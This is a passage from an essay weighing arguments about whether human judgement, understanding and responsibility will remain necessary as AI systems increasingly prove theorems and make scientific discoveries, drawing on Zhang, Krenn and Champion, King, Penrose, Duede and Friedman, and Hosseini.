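AM and Graffiti chose their own questions within a small field, but mathematicians and physicists posed the problems that AI solved in 2026. People also supplied the representations, such as Lisp, tables of graph quantities and Mathlib's definitions. Language models generated the proofs, with months of guidance from Alpöge in the Riemann case and almost none in the nine-loop calculation. Proof checkers tested many of the proofs, and mathematicians tested others. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had vetted the formal statement and ran the checks that settled whether the proof was valid. Mathematicians had also judged these problems important long before any model solved them.

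## The arguments that human judgement will stay necessary

Sozou, Lane, Addis and Gobet concluded in 2017 that human scientists would stay essential. At the time, no language model could prove a hard theorem or plan an experiment. Sozou and colleagues had given their reasons in 2014, arguing that people had to choose sensible assumptions for their program, which evolved theories of memory, and interpret its results.

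Each operator, or basic mental step, in the program came with an error rate and a duration, and the program predicted a person's response time by adding up the durations. If the durations were wrong, the program could still find a theory that fitted the data, but the theory would probably be wrong. The program also could not assess whether a theory that fitted made sense as psychology. These were good reasons to keep human judgement in 2014, though they mostly concern the limits of one kind of program.

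Later writers have added three kinds of argument. Some are predictions, for example that machines won't find new concepts, pick good questions or notice a spoiled experiment, and good enough machines would refute them. Others depend on concepts, such as what it means to understand or discover something. The rest depend on values, such as whose purposes research should serve and who should be responsible for it, and better machines could not settle them.

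### New concepts

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that programs like BACON only searched among possibilities that people had laid out for them. Zheng Zhang, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, made a similar argument about language models in August 2026. He imagines a "science automaton" in which AI writes papers, AI checks them, and the accepted ones feed the next round. He argues that it would only search combinations of existing data, methods and measures. In his view, it could fill gaps in knowledge, for example by finding new uses for old drugs, but extending the limits of science takes a concept from outside the literature, as negative numbers, complex numbers and non-Euclidean geometry once were. His recent example is AlphaFold. Scientists had long treated protein folding as a physics problem, until people at DeepMind recast it as learning to predict shapes from data.

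The difference between combining old concepts and inventing new ones is less sharp than this suggests. A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers with an unusual rule for multiplying:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

A program could list every rule for multiplying the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) that makes each half of the answer by adding or subtracting some of the products ac, ad, bc and bd. Each product can be added, subtracted or left out in each half, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. If the program keeps only the rules that allow division by anything except zero and give the same answer however the multiplications are grouped, every remaining rule gives the complex numbers, sometimes in a different notation.

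A computer would finish the search in a moment. But a person told the program to look at pairs and require division, and the search doesn't show that these numbers help to solve equations, which is why mathematicians wanted them. So Zhang is right that the hard part is often outside the search, but wrong to suggest that searching old material can't produce a new concept.

Machines have also formed concepts without being told what to look for. Khalili and Bouchachia describe neural networks that extracted physical concepts from experimental data alone and used them to answer questions about the system. Researchers struggled to translate what the networks had learned into properties a physicist could interpret, so a machine may already have had a new representation that nobody could read. One clear case of an automated research system finding a previously unknown law would refute the prediction,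 but Zhang wrote that he knew of none.

### Interesting questions

Scientists also have to decide what is worth asking. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want machines to be able to do this too, and explain why nobody knows how to build one that can. Krenn leads the Artificial Scientist Lab at the University of Tübingen. He and his colleagues asked more than 100 heads of research groups at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found ideas generated by an AI system. The team now has ratings for more than 4,000 ideas and still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

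Computer scientists can measure some of what goes into judgement. *Surprisal* measures how unlikely an observation was, and *Bayesian surprise* measures how much it changes someone's beliefs. Suppose a person who is certain that a coin is fair tosses it 1,000 times. The exact sequence has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, because any particular sequence is extremely unlikely. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because the person learns nothing about the coin. An experiment that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 90 per cent has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.53 bits.

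Bayesian surprise is the better guide to what a scientist would care about, but it can give the same score to a hypothesis about cancer and one about the number of pebbles on a beach. It also leaves out the sense of beauty or elegance that scientists often describe as part of surprise, according to a study of more than 200 scientists that Krenn and Champion cite.

A machine may not need a definition. A model could learn from the 4,000 ratings to predict what heads of research groups will like, much as language models learned grammar without being given the rules. It would then reproduce the tastes of today's heads, which is a problem if important ideas look strange at first. King warns that a system built to maximise immediate impact may reject the unlikely path that leads to a major discovery. But grant committees are often accused of the same thing, so this isn't much of an argument for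 people over machines.

### Checking results at the bench

Written descriptions of experiments leave out much of what experienced scientists know. King gives the example of an instruction to put yeast in a liquid and leave it overnight, with shaking, at 30 degrees. The instruction omits the starting number of cells. Overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and shaking could mean 20 revolutions a minute or 400. Each choice can change the state of the cells, and so the result. Even a model trained on every published protocol may lack an experienced yeast biologist's knowledge of what is normal in the laboratory.

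The same experience helps when a result is unexpected. The hypothesis may be wrong, but the sample may also have been contaminated, the instrument may have drifted, or the analysis may contain a mistake. An experiment never tests one idea by itself, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the equipment, the materials and the theory behind the measurement. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. In Epoch AI's study, a model mistook a fault in its own set-up for a finding, and the A-Lab's developers counted disordered versions of known materials as new compounds.

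One reply is that people can write this knowledge down. King and his colleagues developed formal vocabularies that describe laboratory actions precisely enough for a robot to carry them out. Machines can also run diagnostic experiments, such as a positive control, which is a test that should produce an effect if the equipment works. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the equipment, and the original result isn't yet evidence against the theory. Repeating the experiment on a different instrument can show whether the first instrument caused the effect. But someone has to think of a possible fault before testing for it, and experienced people are still much better at that than machines in an unfamiliar laboratory.

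A second reply is that human checking can make things worse. King cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were most common in decision-making tasks, and deciding whether to accept a result is such a task. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, but human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was better.

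Those experiments covered people and AI in general, so the averages may not apply to a chemist who reads X-ray patterns for a living. But they count against the assumption that adding a person always makes a result safer. The argument from bench experience holds only where the person is better at finding the error, and that has to be measured for each task. Even then, checking uses up part of the time that AI saves.

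### Losing the skill to supervise

People may lose any advantage they now have at checking, because they learned by doing the work that machines are taking over. King points out that junior scientists acquire judgement by reading papers, writing code, preparing samples and inspecting data, and he expects many of these tasks to be automated early. Someone who has never done an experiment by hand may be unable to work out why an automated one failed. As machines improve, people get less practice, yet the cases left to them are likely to be the unusual and dangerous ones.

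Zhang thinks this has already begun. A colleague told him about a doctoral student who had used a mathematically elegant method that did not improve performance. When the colleague asked why, the student didn't know, because an AI had suggested the method. Zhang also describes FARS, a system from a Shanghai company that wrote 100 short AI papers in 228 hours. A professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University told him that FARS's papers would rank among the bottom three of six by the standard of an average doctoral student there. Zhang asked where the best three would come from if students never wrote the weaker ones.

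Writing matters for the same reason. In Zhang's field, computer systems, a paper takes about nine months, and researchers often think of a cleaner design only as they write up the first one. Some people object that a newspaper editor can have excellent judgement without writing articles, but Zhang answers that the editor used to be a reporter. He expects the loss to be hard to reverse, because universities reward output and a student who refuses AI help will fall behind one who accepts it.

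This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence so far is a few anecdotes, and institutions can reduce the risk. Airlines address a similar problem with autopilots partly by making pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Universities could require students to do some research unaided, though degrees would then take longer. King would redesign scientific training around verification, experimental design and recognising when a model has failed. He adds that scientists already use instruments without understanding every transistor in them.

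The argument also supports keeping people in practice only for as long as machines need supervision, so it can't show that people will always be needed. If machines become more reliable than any supervisor, the lost skill will matter much less, just as few people now need to check a calculator by hand.

### Penrose and the limits of computation

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose tried to show that no computer could match human insight. His argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. Gödel showed that for any such system covering ordinary arithmetic, one can write a statement about numbers, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would have proved something false. So a system that proves only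 true statements can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

Penrose argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, although the system can't prove it. If the mathematician's insight were itself a formal system, it would have its own G, and the mathematician could see that this was true as well, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concluded that insight does not work by computation, and speculated that it depends on undiscovered physics.

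The weak point is the condition that the system proves only true statements. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is free of contradictions, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To know that G itself is true, a mathematician would have to know that the system is free of contradictions. Nobody could know this about a system that contained everything a human mathematician might come to believe, because mathematicians make mistakes and some of their beliefs probably contradict one another.

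The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a different reply in 1990, using chess as an analogy. No practical chess program is guaranteed to force a win, but programs play extremely well because they follow rules of thumb that usually work. Similarly, a mathematician's brain could run an algorithm that recognises many mathematical truths and is sometimes wrong, even if no algorithm recognises them all. Dennett suggested that the brain's algorithm would be one for staying alive, with mathematical ability as a by-product.

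The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's commentary in the same journal issue concerned "second-order" algorithms, which choose between other algorithms. In statistics, for example, different tests of a hypothesis can disagree on the same data, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them, so researchers use judgement. But the lack of an agreed rule doesn't show that this judgement isn't a computation. Language model agents, which are programs, now choose statistical methods too, well or badly.

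Even if Penrose were right, the consequences for science would be small. He never denied that computers could prove hard theorems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's standard axioms. His argument would leave people a special role only in questions that the accepted axioms cannot settle, which most scientists never encounter.

### Whether science needs people who understand it

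Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it constantly but would still want to know why its predictions were right. Many philosophers regard this kind of understanding as the main aim of science.

Krenn and Champion take their definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who proposed in 2005 that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows the kinetic theory of gases can see at once that heating a sealed can of gas will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. The oracle would supply the new pressure to ten decimal places, but it would not help the physicist guess what happens in the next can.

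In 2017 one of Krenn's programs for designing physics experiments led his group to a new way of producing entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. Such solutions usually took weeks to understand. His group then wrote a program called Theseus that represents each experiment as a simple graph and removes every part that isn't needed, so the researchers could usually understand a solution immediately. In one case they extended a solution to a more complicated kind of entanglement than the one the program had worked on.

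In the other case, Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that come from events such as colliding black holes. The program found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the best human ones. The researchers could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why the designs worked.

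If science aims at human understanding, science without people would fail by definition. This argument makes people necessary as readers, a smaller role than discoverer. Krenn and Champion discuss a short story by Ted Chiang in which people with enhanced brains do all original research, and the remaining human scientists spend their careers interpreting it. They ask what would motivate scientists who had become passive students.

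De Regt and Dieks's definition also allows for the possibility that machines understand, although "without an exact calculation" is hard to apply to a machine that is always calculating. Krenn and Champion therefore suggest a teaching test, in which a machine shows that it understands an idea by explaining it well enough for others to use. King describes an older version from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who called a learning system "ultra-strong" if what it teaches people makes them measurably better at the task than studying the data would. In a 2018 experiment, participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a program had learned.

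This turns part of the dispute into something researchers can measure. A machine could pass without understanding as people do, and it would still give people what they say they want from science. The detector designs show that machines won't do this automatically. But six months of failing to understand the designs is weak evidence that nobody ever will, and AI may help here too, as it did by shortening the Riemann proof.

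### Whether a machine can be a discoverer

Some philosophers argue that a machine cannot make a discovery, whatever it produces. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini proposed in 2025 that a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field and the finder has some insight into that competence. Others also require broad knowledge of the subject, so that the discoverer can see how an idea from one area applies in another. Duede and Friedman reject all three conditions in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*.

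The conditions explain some cases well. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, the thousands of clay soldiers buried near the tomb of the first emperor. Most people would not call this a scientific discovery, because the farmers had no idea what they had found. Palaeontologists clearly did make a discovery in 2004, when they found the fossil of Tiktaalik, an animal between fish and four-legged creatures, after working out where such a fossil ought to be.

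Duede and Friedman's main counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967 she was a second-year doctoral student when she noticed a regular signal in the output of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it, but she kept collecting data and showed it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The signal came from the first known pulsar, a star that sends out regular pulses of radio waves. She did not share the Nobel Prize that Hewish received, which many people still consider unjust because they think she made the discovery. Duede and Friedman conclude that a discoverer needs neither deep competence nor insight into the discovery.

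The example is weaker than they suggest. Bell Burnell had helped to build the telescope and had read a great deal of its output, so she knew what interference looked like and could tell that this was something else. That is a kind of competence, though not expertise in the physics of stars. Her case suggests that discoverers need not understand the importance of what they find, but it doesn't show that they need no competence.

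Duede and Friedman propose, instead of the three conditions, that a discoverer is whoever reveals or closes a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, and the palaeontologists closed one. The farmers did neither, because they hit the clay figures by accident and archaeologists did the later work.

Their main machine example is a packing rule found by FunSearch. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a container before anyone knows the size of the next. A common rule, best-fit, puts each item in the fullest container that has room for it. Suppose one container has 4 units of space left, another has 6, and the next item takes up 3. Best-fit puts it in the first container and leaves 1 unit, which may never be filled. Putting it in the second would leave 3 units, enough for another item of the same size. FunSearch's rule packs tightly but avoids leaving small,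 useless spaces, and it beat the common rules on average. Mathematicians knew that a better rule must exist but not what it was, so FunSearch filled a known gap in their knowledge.

A calculator also produces answers nobody knew. Duede and Friedman don't count this as discovery because a calculator only speeds up a method people already have, whereas FunSearch worked out how to get to the answer. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what the system can do, which is close to the kind of condition they set out to remove. It may be more natural to say that discovery does need some ability to search intelligently, and that FunSearch has it.

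They also consider the objection that a discoverer may need to be someone whom other scientists trust and can question, a social standing that today's AI systems mostly lack. They accept this but consider it a historical accident that could change. They point to Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that handwashing prevented deadly fevers in a maternity ward. Other doctors rejected his findings and he died in an asylum, but he had still made the discovery.

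The packing rule works whether or not FunSearch deserves the credit, and Duede and Friedman do not propose to call the system a scientist or give it prizes. Their paper is more useful on what the three abilities do for science. A scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps others decide where to spend their time and money. If machines that can't do this produce many of the findings, institutions will need another way to judge which ones matter.

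### Purposes and responsibility

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that research should stay under human direction even if machines could do it alone. He notes that people have traditionally understood science as an activity that humans plan and judge and that serves human interests. He expects results from autonomous systems to be hard to evaluate, attribute or trust. The dispute between Anthropic and the Copenhagen biologists shows that attribution can already be difficult.

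Hosseini also doubts the benefits of autonomous AI. Claims that it will make science cheaper often leave out the cost of developing it, its environmental effects and the pay of the people who check it. In his view, it also won't solve climate change, because governments already have the evidence and the plans and need to act on them. He prefers "AI in the loop", in which people do the research and AI checks and strengthens it.

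The point about climate policy is good, since some problems don't depend on a discovery, but others do. A patient with liver fibrosis needs a drug that nobody has found yet, and may not mind much who finds it. Science has always been a human activity, but its history can't settle how people should do it in future. Hosseini's alternative has advantages, because scientists would keep their skills and machines already check mathematics better than people do. But it would give up any discoveries that autonomous systems can make and people can't.

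The argument from responsibility is harder to answer. King points out that an AI system can't be dismissed, lose a professional licence, go to prison or compensate anyone it harms. He therefore wants institutions to decide, before each system starts work, who may authorise each kind of experiment, who can stop it, who verifies its conclusions and who is legally accountable. He warns that having a person approve the output at the end gives only an illusion of accountability unless that person has the time, knowledge and authority to intervene.

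Law and custom already make people necessary for patents and scientific papers. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent, American law also requires a human inventor, and scientific journals generally do not accept AI systems as authors. But a person can be responsible for research without doing it, just as the head of an airline is responsible for flights without flying the planes. Parliaments and journals could also change these rules, whether or not machines improve.

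Someone must also decide what research is for. A laboratory with money for one project may have to choose between a treatment for malaria and one for baldness. A machine might predict how many people each would help, and by how much, but those figures do not determine how to weigh a child's life against the comfort of a million adults. King argues that a system may generate its own scientific questions within a field, but that people should set the aims it serves and the limits on what it may do. He also wants the communities that research affects to take part in those decisions.

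A critic could reply that people already delegate such choices to committees, and that a machine might represent the public's wishes more faithfully. That is possible, but people would still have to decide to hand over the choice and be able to take it back. The argument is therefore strong as a claim about what ought to happen, but people may not in fact keep control.

### The opposing forecast

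King doubts that most of the practical limits will last. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which has a deadline of 2050, grew out of a workshop in London in February 2020. King's test for meeting it requires that the machine contribute the decisive idea itself, that others independently confirm the result, and that the machine be able to repeat the achievement on more than one problem.

King lists many things that people still do better than machines, including noticing that someone has framed a problem wrongly, improvising in an unfamiliar setting, recognising an important anomaly, inventing instruments and settling disagreements through institutions. But he calls these "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries" and cites chess as a precedent. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version 3½–2½ a year later. For some time afterwards, a person and a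 computer could play very well as a team, because the person contributed strategy and the computer contributed calculation. As programs improved, the human contribution could become neutral or harmful. King expects the same to happen in parts of science, at different times in different fields.

Some writers go further and see human limits as the obstacle. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that new fundamental physics or theories in biology may be too difficult for people to develop alone, so AI may have to lead. King gives the example of a yeast cell, in which thousands of genes, proteins and other molecules interact. No one can keep all of these interactions in mind, so machines would have to run a complete model, and people would question it. This is a good argument that people will need machines, but it doesn't show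 that machines could do without people, since someone may still have to notice that the model is answering the wrong question.

Most published forecasts are for a partnership between people and AI. In their literature review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do the large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to problem framing, critical judgement and accountability. This is the view of 16 authors who work on such systems, not the result of a poll of scientists.

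King also writes that the best scientific systems will combine people and machines "for the foreseeable future", but his reasons differ from those of Sozou and colleagues, who thought in 2017 that people were needed to make assumptions and interpret results. King expects machines to take over more of that work as they improve, leaving people mostly to set social objectives, weigh consequences and govern the machines.
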